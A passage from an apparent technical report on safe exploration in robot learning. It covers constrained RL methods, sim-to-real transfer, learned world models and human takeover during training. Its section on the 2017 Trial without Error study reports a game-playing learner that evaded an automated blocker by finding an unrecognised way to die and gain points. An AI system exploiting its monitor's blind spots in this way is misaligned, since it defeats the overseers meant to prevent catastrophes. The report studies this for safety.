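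The team tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a target behind three tyres, despite delays in the controls and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward of that starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The team got a similar result with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

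The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget. The cost of contact was the car's kinetic energy, so a bump at half the speed counted a quarter as much. This is a sensible measure for a toy-sized car and a soft obstacle. The experiment is good evidence that SOOPER can improve a policy on a fast machine without frequent hard collisions, but five repetitions provide little evidence about rare ones.

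### Testing a policy on many possible machines

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues, who include several of SOOPER's developers, published a method called SBSRL that handles uncertainty differently. Instead of adding a surcharge, it draws a number of complete models, each a different guess at how the machine behaves, and requires a policy to meet the budget on all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every sampled model } f^m.$$

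The reserve $\Delta$ allows for the gap between the real machine and the most similar model. Suppose the budget is 5, the reserve is 0.5, and five models predict costs of 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 2.9 and 4.6. The average is 3.7, but SBSRL rejects the policy because the last model's prediction exceeds 4.5, the budget minus the reserve.

In experiments, checking every model made SBSRL safer. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limit at every stage, but a version that checked only the average prediction did not. On a race car like SOOPER's, over three repetitions, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on an average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

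SBSRL also explores more selectively. SOOPER's bonus for uncertainty needs tuning, because too large a bonus sends the machine to places that don't matter for its task. SBSRL instead requires each episode to encounter at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the learner uses it. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration ends. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

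Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method tries meets the budget and the final one is nearly optimal. As with SafeOpt, "optimal" means the best policy that the learner can reach through a connected series of safe ones.

The safety proof holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the real machine everywhere. With four state variables, a norm limit of 2 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula from Vignola and colleagues requires about 8,900 models, before counting a term that grows as the required match gets closer. With 45 variables, the number in the race car's observations, it requires about $4\times10^{39}$. They acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. The version on the car used a small set of neural networks, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiment rather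 than the theorem.

### Could an engineer check the assumptions?

Safe trials can disprove an assumption, but they can't confirm that it holds for actions nobody has tried, as with machines A and B. An engineer therefore has to justify each assumption partly from physics, the machine's design or other machines of the same kind.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Can an engineer check it? |
|---|---|---|
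| One starting setting or policy is safe | All | Largely, with enough supervised runs |
| The response has a slope limit of known size | SafeOpt, LoSBO, Berkenkamp and colleagues, SOOPER | Sometimes, from limits on force, mass and speed |
| The norm is below a known limit | SafeOpt, SOOPER, SBSRL | Not from ordinary engineering knowledge |
| Disturbances are Gaussian and independent from step to step | SOOPER, SBSRL | Partly, by comparing predictions with logs |
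| The real machine stays within the model's stated uncertainty | All except LoSBO | Only where there are data |
| The machine behaves the same way in every episode | All | Partly, by repeating a test movement and looking for drift |
| The fallback costs no more than the best safe policy from any state | SOOPER | No, because the best policy is unknown |

The safe starting policy is the easiest to test. If the budget is 0.1 crashes per episode, about 30 episodes without a crash are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a policy meets it. But SOOPER's fallback may take over in a state it would never have entered by itself, such as high speed near a tyre, so it makes sense to test it from states like that too.

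Contact makes the slope limit doubtful. A gripper one millimetre above a table exerts no force on it, but two millimetres lower it may exert a great deal. A slope limit high enough to cover this change would make exploration very slow everywhere else, while one that ignored it would fail where the gripper has to work. The race car's task was easier because it involved avoiding contact.

Wear undermines the assumption that the machine stays the same, as the Open Ant's worn feet showed. These models weight old data as heavily as new data, and their uncertainty falls as data accumulate, even if the machine has since changed.

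The weakest points are the norm limit and the accuracy of the model's uncertainty. In the theorems, the norm limit guarantees that the uncertainty is accurate. The versions that ran on the cars used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and these networks aren't guaranteed to disagree wherever they are wrong. If they all learned from the same cautious driving, they may all make the same mistake about a skid. Wendl and colleagues found the networks' estimates reliable in their tests, which is encouraging for similar tasks but doesn't show that the estimates would be reliable on a different machine.

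If the last assumption in the table fails, SOOPER may learn a policy that earns less reward, but it still stays within the budget.

### Average cost, single states and resets

Even if every assumption held, SOOPER and SBSRL would guarantee only that the expected cost stays within a budget, and a policy could meet that budget and still cause rare disasters. This puts both methods at the lowest of Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety. The guarantee can also fail with probability up to $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ and 100 robots that learn separately, five could exceed their budgets without contradicting the theorem.

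Some methods limit danger state by state. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, consider a robot that doesn't know which places are dangerous and may skid as it moves. In the basic version of their method, a state counts as safe only if its danger is below a threshold, the robot can reach it without passing through unsafe states, and the robot can get back. They also used the method to let a robot arm handle unfamiliar objects.

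For this stricter kind of safety, Shinde and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the probability of each outcome when it moves, including how likely it is to skid, and has to learn only where the dangers are. SOOPER and SBSRL have to learn how the machine moves, and the papers on both methods leave state-by-state guarantees for such machines to future work.

They also leave open how to learn without resets. SOOPER's proof assumes that each episode starts in conditions where the fallback policy is safe, and that the fallback, once it takes over, keeps control until the episode ends. On a machine that never resets, the episode would never end, so the learner could not try anything new after the fallback first took over.

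## Can the dangerous trials be done in a simulator or avoided with recorded data?

Developers can do nearly all of the trial and error for walking in a simulator. For tasks that depend on contact with objects, simulators and recorded data replace the clumsiest trials, but the policy often still needs practice on the real machine.

A good enough simulator or set of recorded data would make most research on safe exploration unnecessary. A machine that learns from either one and then runs a frozen policy never explores near people. It can still break things, but safer exploration wouldn't prevent that. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), an essay by a member of a Google robotics team, lists fewer safety worries during learning among the well-known arguments for simulation.

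Developers can replace real trials with a physics simulator, with recordings of earlier attempts, or with a learned model that predicts what would happen next.

### Training on many slightly wrong simulators

A simulator calculates the next state from the current state $x_t$, the command $u_t$ and a set of physical parameters $e$, such as masses. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between the simulated and the real next state:

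$$x_{t+1}^{\text{sim}}=f_{\text{sim}}(x_t,u_t,e),\qquad x_{t+1}^{\text{real}}=f_{\text{real}}(x_t,u_t).$$

Engineers never know $e$ exactly, so they usually train on many versions of it, a technique called domain randomisation. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward over a range of parameters $p(e)$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{e\sim p(e)}\big[V_\pi(e)\big].$$

Engineers choose which quantities to vary and how widely, then train one policy on thousands of virtual robots, as Figure did for its humanoid.

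The training range can be too narrow or too wide. Suppose a gripper has to hold a 0.5 kg part between two fingers. If the friction coefficient is $\mu$, each finger must press with a force of at least $mg/(2\mu)$. If training covers coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, a policy that presses with 6.2 newtons never drops the part in simulation. But an oily part with a coefficient of 0.3 needs 8.2 newtons, so it slips. Extending the range down to 0.1 would prevent that, but the policy would then press with about 25 newtons on every part and might crush a soft one.

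Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe the same drawback in walking. Randomisation makes a policy robust, but the policy learns an average solution that isn't the best one for any particular robot or floor. They still describe training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to develop walking controllers.

Recent projects show how much engineering the method takes. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot's policy on 4,096 simulated copies at once, varying foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1 along with body mass, centre of mass and starting posture. The policy transferred poorly to the real robot until the team added a neural network that imitated the real motors. *HuMBLE* (2026) varied link masses, joint friction and errors in the joints' zero positions for humanoids, and added rough simulated ground after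 real robots kept stumbling when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. Engineers therefore learn what to randomise partly from real robots' falls, even when the policy never explores on a real robot.

The method also works for some fast tasks. Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) describes LATENT, a system that trained a humanoid to play tennis in simulation, starting from fragments of human movement. The training varied the ball's bounce coefficient from 0.71 to 0.79 and its air drag from 0.01 to 0.04. At a public event in August, a humanoid using the system kept up rallies of more than 20 exchanges with human players.

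### When the real conditions fall outside the range

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested the limits of randomisation on TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and balances on small point feet. The original training had covered loads from −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. When they strapped 15 kg to the robot's torso or made it walk on oil, the frozen policy failed all five real trials in each condition.

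A wider range did not solve the problem. In a second simulator, Dai and colleagues compared several ways of preparing the robot. The table shows the share of ten-second stretches the robot completed without failing.

| Preparation | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges that include both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with a policy that infers the conditions from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
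| Simulator with mass and friction fitted to recorded data | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model fitted to the same data | 97% | 99% |

The wide-range policy crouched and walked on its knees, which kept it stable but counted as a failure. The fitted simulator failed on the slippery floor. The fitting procedure estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, so the learner found a good policy for a floor with much more grip.

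Randomising a quantity during training can make a policy worse. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking robot trained with randomised friction fell in some real trials on uneven ground, while a policy trained without any randomisation performed well.

### Contact, friction and soft objects

Walking suits simulation because the floor hardly responds to the robot. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts it with hammering, where a simulator has to reproduce all the forces between hand and handle. If those forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that works only in simulation. According to Lee, current simulators can't reproduce rope, balloons or half-full wine glasses well enough for training.

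Some existing simulators make such errors with cloth. *SimWeaver* (2026) reports that in one, the simulation became unstable and an attempt to pick up a garment failed, while another let cloth pass through rigid objects. A robot trained in the second could learn to pull a shirt through a table edge. *SimWeaver*'s own simulator avoided both faults on the same movements, so better software can solve at least some of the problem.

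*ConCent* (2026) argues that randomisation has fundamental limits when a simulator gets the structure of the contact wrong. For example, if a simulated peg touches the wrong side of a hole, varying the friction won't move the point of contact. Transfer from simulation is easier for rigid parts of known shape. *ConCent* credits an earlier system, IndustReal, with reliable transfer on assembly tasks for which engineers had exact computer models of the parts.

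Small geometric errors can also make a working policy hazardous. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, reports a test in which the real table was 6 mm higher than expected. A rigid gripper running a policy trained in simulation lifted the object in 36.7 percent of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3 percent. The same policy was safer on a gripper that gave way on contact, which lifted the object in 63.3 percent of attempts and triggered a stop in 16.7 percent.

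Hands with several fingers add points of contact where errors can occur. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), one baseline that learned finger movements by reinforcement learning in simulation succeeded in 16 of 35 real trials. The baseline policies failed mainly because of misaligned contact and weak grasps.

### Learning from recordings

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, usually by controlling the robot remotely, and the policy learns to give the same commands in the same situations. The robot moves during the recording, but a person chooses every action, so the learner does no exploring.

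Small mistakes then take the robot into situations that nobody demonstrated. Suppose each step has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%.$$

Once off the demonstrated path, the policy has no example to follow and may drift further away.

The demonstrations can come from a simulator. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to objects and move them, using a pretrained vision-language-action model. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations, the robot completed 43.3 percent of real attempts, close to the 46.7 percent it completed after training on 100 real ones. When the team moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, a version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the version trained on 100 real ones. The second comparison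 favours simulation because the simulated set was eight times as large and covered a wider range of layouts, but adding examples without using robot time is a real advantage of simulation.

If the recordings include rewards, a reinforcement learner can try to improve on the recorded behaviour without acting, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is that the learner can't test its estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$ of future reward. A learner that explores corrects an overestimate soon after it tries the action, but an offline learner may settle on an action because its estimate is too high. Offline methods therefore penalise actions that the data don't cover, which keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Frey and colleagues find that offline methods have not yet proved effective for legged locomotion.

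Recordings contain especially little information about danger. If careful operators hit something in one attempt in 1,000, then 10,000 recorded attempts contain about ten collisions. A robot learning from them sees thousands of good ways to carry a cup, but almost no evidence of how close it can get to a shelf before hitting it.

A team can record unsafe actions on purpose, as people did under supervision for the surgical robot in the Recovery RL experiments. On hardware, this still involves dangerous trials, but they happen earlier and people are in charge of them.

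### Practising inside a learned model

A policy can practise in a model learned from recorded data, like the one SOOPER uses. The model predicts the results of actions, even ones that are not in the recordings.

Dai and colleagues used this approach to rescue their two-legged robot:

1. They trained the policy and the model together in a simulator.
2. They ran 20 policies from different stages of training on the real robot, collecting about 30 minutes of data for each condition.
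3. They adjusted the model to fit those data.
4. They improved the policy entirely inside the adjusted model and put it back on the robot.

The new policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of only 55 percent.

The second step matters most for safety. A model trained on recordings from one good policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately in the simulator. More varied data reduced such errors. In a simulated test, the final policy's score rose from 0.15 with data from one policy to 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320. Recordings of a single competent policy are the safest to collect, but they produced the worst model. The policies used on real robots included unfinished ones and some with added noise. Dai and colleagues chose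 policies that stayed controllable, but the 30 minutes of data collection were still a form of exploration. They name safer data collection as the next problem to solve.

A policy trained in a learned model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Dai and colleagues varied the length of the imagined episodes to see how far ahead the model's predictions held. The policy succeeded in 93.6 percent of simulated tests on the slippery floor when trained with two-second episodes, but in only 12.6 percent with 20-second episodes, in which errors had longer to accumulate. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever several versions of the model disagreed. Without the penalty, success fell to 77.6 percent. With a penalty ten times as large, it fell to 60.4 percent because the policy could hardly change.

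### SafeDojo's contact predictor

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model and adds a prediction of danger. The policy proposes eight commands at a time, and a learned model predicts the eight video frames the robot's camera would record as a result.

Two smaller networks evaluate each imagined attempt. One scores progress on the task from the predicted frames. The other, the contact predictor, uses the model's current internal state and the proposed commands to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps. The attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.

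The learner compares 16 attempts from the same starting point. If $\hat A_i^r$ is how much better attempt $i$ did than the others on the task, and $\hat A_i^c$ is how much more dangerous it was, the learner reinforces attempts according to

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^r-\eta\,\hat A_i^c.$$

Imaginary collisions trigger the penalty, and the weight $\eta$ adjusts as in the Lagrangian method, with a budget of 0.2 for the average cost.

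The contact predictor needed examples of collisions, and all of them came from a conventional simulator. For each group of tasks, the team used 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which included a collision. They then adapted the system to real Franka arms using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

In the real-world tests, a box stood in the robot's path. The table shows how often each method completed each task without touching the box, out of ten trials per task. WoVR also trains inside a learned model but has no explicit safety constraint.

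| Task | Demonstrations only | WoVR | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Pick out an apple and put it on a plate | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Put bread in a toaster | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Stack two blocks | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Stack two blocks with two arms | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 10% | 22% | 70% |

If touching the box is allowed, WoVR completed 66 percent of the tasks, not far below SafeDojo's 76 percent. The difference in safe success was large, which suggests that the contact predictor accounts for much of that difference. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to avoid a known kind of collision without having any real ones.

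The evidence is weaker for other kinds of collisions. On simulated tasks with obstacles in unfamiliar positions, SafeDojo's lead over the best alternative shrank to 0.1 percentage points (49.6 against 49.5 percent). The predictor also learned only whether contact occurred, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard impact. Three of SafeDojo's 38 successful real-world attempts involved contact with the box, which would be too many if the contact were with a person.

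### Will robots stop practising on hardware?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder argues by analogy with language models that reinforcement learning for robots will move into simulation. Developers trained language models first to imitate text from the web, then to imitate carefully chosen examples, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder places robot learning in the imitation stages. In Vedder's view, imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and people can't supply corrections for every new task, so reinforcement learning has to make robots reliable.

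Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning method will be to rebuild real situations in a traditional physics simulator, train there, and return to the real robot. If he is right, the need to practice on hardware is temporary. Companies are investing in training in simulation. World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional scenes, took over the simulation company SceniX in July. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many adjustable simulated ones.

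Lee's argument about contact suggests that simulation will often be inadequate, because most paid work for robots is more like hammering than walking. Where simulation fails, companies have to pay people to produce data or deploy an imperfect robot and let it improve by trial and error. Lee considers both slow and expensive.

Results from real practice support part of that view. The LEGO-sorting and cable-plugging robots improved greatly with less than half an hour of practice each. Both started with policies learned from demonstrations, and practice on hardware closed much of the gap that imitation had left. But nobody trained those robots the same way in a carefully rebuilt simulator, so the results don't show that simulation would have failed.

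To be worthwhile, Vedder's method has to produce an accurate simulation of each new kind of contact with less effort than half an hour of small, bounded corrections on a real arm. That seems unlikely soon for a cable or a floppy bag. Simulation is clearly better for a humanoid learning to get up after a fall, because each real mistake is expensive and the floor is simple to model.

### What remains for the real machine

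A policy that has stopped learning also can't adapt when the machine or its work changes. The Open Ant robot's feet wore down within hours, and a factory may change its product several times a year.

Simulated training can prepare a policy for some later changes to the robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a test in which a humanoid's hardware was modified after training. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation had walked well in the laboratory, but after the change they all fell on rough ground. Policies trained with extra, varying forces at the joints kept walking. When a change goes beyond what training covered, developers can retrain in a simulator, but they first need real data to find out what changed.

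The table gives a rough judgement of how much exploration still has to be done on hardware. This judgement is based on a few studies of each kind of task.

| Task | Real exploration still needed |
|---|---|
| Walking on ordinary ground | Almost none |
| Walking with an unforeseen load or surface | Perhaps half an hour of varied data, or none if training covered the change |
| Moving rigid objects past obstacles | Little, if a failure rate of around 30 percent is acceptable |
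| Inserting and assembling rigid parts | None in some cases with exact models of the parts, otherwise minutes to hours |
| Handling cloth, cables or liquids | Probably most of what demonstrations leave undone |

The remaining exploration is milder than learning from scratch because the robot starts with a policy that mostly works. But it mostly happens in tasks where the robot has to touch things, so a rule that keeps the robot away from objects can't make the practice safe.

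## Can a person keep a robot safe while it learns?

A person who watches a robot learn can prevent accidents that develop slowly and visibly. Faster accidents are over before anyone can react, so preventing them requires automatic protection. Operators often take over while real robot arms practise, but researchers mostly use these takeovers to speed up learning. Their studies report how often the robot succeeds and how much the operator has to do, but seldom count damage or injuries.

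### A training session with an operator

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, describe how a two-armed robot learns to plug in a phone charger. Most of the researchers who developed BEE work at AgiBot, and they tested it on three real tasks and one simulated one. One arm lifts the cable while the other grasps the charger and pushes it into a socket. A frozen vision-language-action model controls the approach. Practice begins near the socket, where an error of a few millimetres can ruin the attempt:

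1. The frozen model proposes the next ten commands, which cover a third of a second.
2. A small network adds a learned correction for the seven joints of the arm that holds the charger, plus random noise of about 1 percent of the usual variation in the commands.
3. An operator watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from.
4. The operator presses a button when the charger is in, which gives the learner its only reward.

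The robot makes 70 attempts like this. The learner also starts with about 20 earlier attempts that contain human corrections.

### How takeovers become training data

BEE stores its data the same way as HIL-SERL, an influential system that Luo, Xu and colleagues described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One receives every training step. The other starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and also receives a copy of each step the operator controlled. The learner draws half of every training batch from each store.

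The learner therefore trains on each human step more often than on each robot step. Suppose a session has produced 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them under human control, leaving aside the demonstrations. The learner draws a given human step with probability $0.5/1{,}000+0.5/10{,}000=0.00055$ and a given robot step with probability $0.5/10{,}000=0.00005$, so it sees the human step 11 times as often.

A takeover shows the learner how to get out of trouble, but not what would have happened without help. If the operator pulls the charger back just before it jams, the data contain no jam. If the operator then finishes the task, the learner may credit part of the reward to the robot's bad approach. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these takeovers inflate the learner's estimates of future reward. Another method, RLIF, counts the start of a takeover as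 a negative reward, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *UniIntervene++*.

BEE also turns takeovers into a constraint. For each corrected step it keeps both the frozen model's proposal and the operator's command. A network learns from these pairs to predict the operator's command $\hat a_i$ for each component $i$ of the action, and how much such corrections vary, $\sigma_i$. The policy's own command $a_i$ should then satisfy

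$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of components and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed limit. On the charger task, the spread of human corrections differed about threefold between joints. The same departure from the operator's command therefore counts roughly nine times as much for the most consistent joint as for the least consistent one.

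This constraint measures disagreement with the operator, which isn't the same as danger. Corrections may vary in a given direction because that direction is harmless, or because the operator has rarely had to deal with trouble there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, and rare dangers produce few corrections. Training also enforces the limit through an adjustable weight, as the Lagrangian method does, so the policy can exceed the limit, and the share of violations settled well above zero.

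A correction doesn't show why the operator stepped in. Someone who moves a mug away from a coffee machine may be worried about a collision or about tipping the mug. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the operator to describe the problem in words. A vision-language model then converts five to eight corrections per task into rules, such as keeping the mug clear of the machine near the tray. The robot uses these rules to choose among a frozen policy's proposals. On real tasks, the robot made 61.0 percent of the possible progress with this method, compared with 35.1 percent with the next best one. The method doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learner could use such rules to define costs.

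### Blocking every catastrophe in a video game

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted a learner that never took an action its overseer considered unacceptable, a stricter aim than that of the recent robot studies.

In tests on three Atari games, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, when the game ran at full speed.

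| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One in 10,000 frames, down from one in 200 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When catastrophic actions were heavily penalized but not blocked, it caused fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. If the policy is still changing, a long period without mistakes is therefore weak evidence that an overseer can leave.

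In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the learner replay the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to a corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. Since exploiting the blocker's errors raised the score, training rewarded the learner for finding them. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate 20-fold but not to zero.

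They also estimated how much human time a blocker needs:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had become careful, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With a learner that careful from the start, collecting the same examples would have taken 110 days. A pretrained robot has the same drawback as a pupil for such a blocker's lessons: it makes few of the mistakes that the blocker has to recognise.

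### Results on robot arms

HIL-SERL made human takeover practical for robots that learn from camera images. Luo and colleagues trained robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble shelf panels, fit a car dashboard and thread a timing belt, among other tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took six. On each of 12 tasks, the final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts, which makes a true failure rate above 3 percent unlikely. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 percent of attempts on average.

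Live corrections mattered for learning. When the robot had ten times the usual number of demonstrations but the operator never took over, its success rate fell to 48 percent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. On the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted the operator's share of control, that share fell to zero by the end of training.

On contact tasks, a low-level controller provided a safeguard in addition to the operator. It let the arm yield when it touched something and limited the commands it received, so that the learner could try random actions. For one fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues considered live correction impractical and used 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

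BEE tackles longer tasks (30 to 60 seconds) with fewer attempts. The last column below gives the share of control steps during training in which the operator was in charge.

| Task | Success before practice | Success with BEE | Human control in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
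| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 90.0% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 91.2% | 30.5% |

The success rates for the charger and cloth tasks cover only the difficult final phase. On the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for nearly two thirds of the practice, so the result is little evidence of how safely the learner would have behaved alone. RLT, a similar method that doesn't model how consistent the corrections are, averaged 57.5 percent success with 49.0 percent human control.

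Zhao and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on the snack and bowl tasks, but it never succeeded, and the operator had control more than 90 percent of the time. HIL-SERL trains its policy from scratch, and a few dozen attempts were not enough to learn such long tasks. Starting from a pretrained policy can therefore reduce the operator's work considerably.

### Letting software decide when to intervene

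Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate most takeovers. Their system estimates the robot's progress $V_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and intervenes when progress stalls. Its score is

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the expected progress per step, $\Delta V$ is the actual progress, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered, and $\gamma_r$ makes older steps count for less. When the score is high enough, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt.

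Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the robot makes none for five steps. Ignoring $\gamma_r$, the score is $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ if the task is 30 percent complete, but only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ if it is 90 percent complete, when a memory card may already be pressing against its slot. An arm that moves quickly towards its target also gets a low score, even if someone's hand is in the way. Deng and colleagues designed the trigger to detect unproductive attempts, and they still want a person present for rare or unsafe failures.

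On five real tasks, the system reduced human control to 14.6 percent of steps, compared with 34.3 percent for HIL-SERL, and raised the success rate from 81 to 88 percent. In October, Lin and colleagues reduced human control to 0.77 percent with UniIntervene++. Their software learns when to let the policy act, when to guide the arm back to a demonstrated path, and when to run a program written for the task. It also sometimes makes the policy work unaided to test whether it still needs help. The success rate averaged 89.7 percent after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task.

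Software still intervened in about 55 percent of the steps, handling the routine corrections. The remaining human takeovers were mostly emergencies early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. On the fastest task, plugging in a USB connector, the operator had control for 0.96 percent of about 18,000 steps, or about 17 seconds in 29 minutes. Staying alert for the rest of that time is hard. The Uber operator in Tempe, who had a similar job, was looking at a phone.

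### What takeover rates leave out

A takeover rate measures human effort, and it depends on the operator as well as the robot. Two studies, one by Deng and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same type of arm. It succeeded 85 percent of the time in both, but the operator controlled 30.5 percent of steps in one and 63.1 percent in the other.

A low intervention rate can mean that the robot rarely got into trouble, or that the operator tolerated more trouble before stepping in. Under BEE's rule, the operator steps in only if the robot can't recover by itself, so a charger that scrapes the socket before going in needs no takeover and counts as a success. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another study of human corrections on a real arm, also evaluates success, human intervention and efficiency.

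Luo and colleagues come closest to reporting on damage. They used their trained policies to assemble a computer, and it started up, which they take as a sign that training had not harmed its delicate parts. This is encouraging, but one computer is too few to estimate a damage rate.

The robot studies therefore show that a person can guide a learner through hours of contact with fragile objects, but not how much harm the person prevented. Saunders and colleagues could estimate this in their games because they also ran learners without oversight and counted the catastrophes. A robotics team could make a similar comparison with cheap parts, a force sensor and a recorded reason for each takeover.

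### Too many actions and too little time

Human oversight can fail when a robot takes too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or takes them too quickly to judge.

The number of actions is manageable for one arm. BEE's 70 attempts at hanging up a snack packet involve between 63,000 and 126,000 commands. Checking them all at 0.8 seconds each, the time a person needed in Pong, would take 14 to 28 hours. The attempts take only 35 to 70 minutes in total, because the operator watches the whole movement and steps in occasionally.

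A fleet is harder to supervise than a single robot. If ten robots each need help from a person 12.2 percent of the time, as on the charger task, an average of 1.2 need help at any moment. If each needs help only 0.77 percent of the time, one operator could usually cope. Assuming the robots get into trouble independently, there is about a 7 percent chance that a second one needs help while the operator is busy with the first. But the 0.77 percent rate comes from sessions with a single arm, and someone watching ten would notice problems later.

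Lack of time is the more serious limit. An arm that moves at speed $v$ travels

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops, if the operator needs time $t$ to react and the arm brakes at rate $a$. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², that is about 5 cm at 0.1 m/s and 75 cm at 1 m/s. The software can add to the delay. As Zhao and colleagues write their algorithm, it checks for a takeover once per group of commands, which is every third of a second on the charger task and every two thirds of a second on the snack task. If the real system works the same way, an arm moving at 1 m/s could travel up to another 67 cm.

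No operator can react fast enough when a robot is about to make contact. A charger moving at 5 cm/s touches a socket 5 mm away in a tenth of a second, so the force limit has to protect both. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by slowing the games down and choosing catastrophes that the player could still avoid at the last moment, but an operator can't slow down a falling humanoid robot.

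### When the learner asks for help

Instead of relying on a person to notice trouble, a robot could ask for help before acting. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can work. In each round, their learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, the chance of getting through $T$ rounds is

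$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

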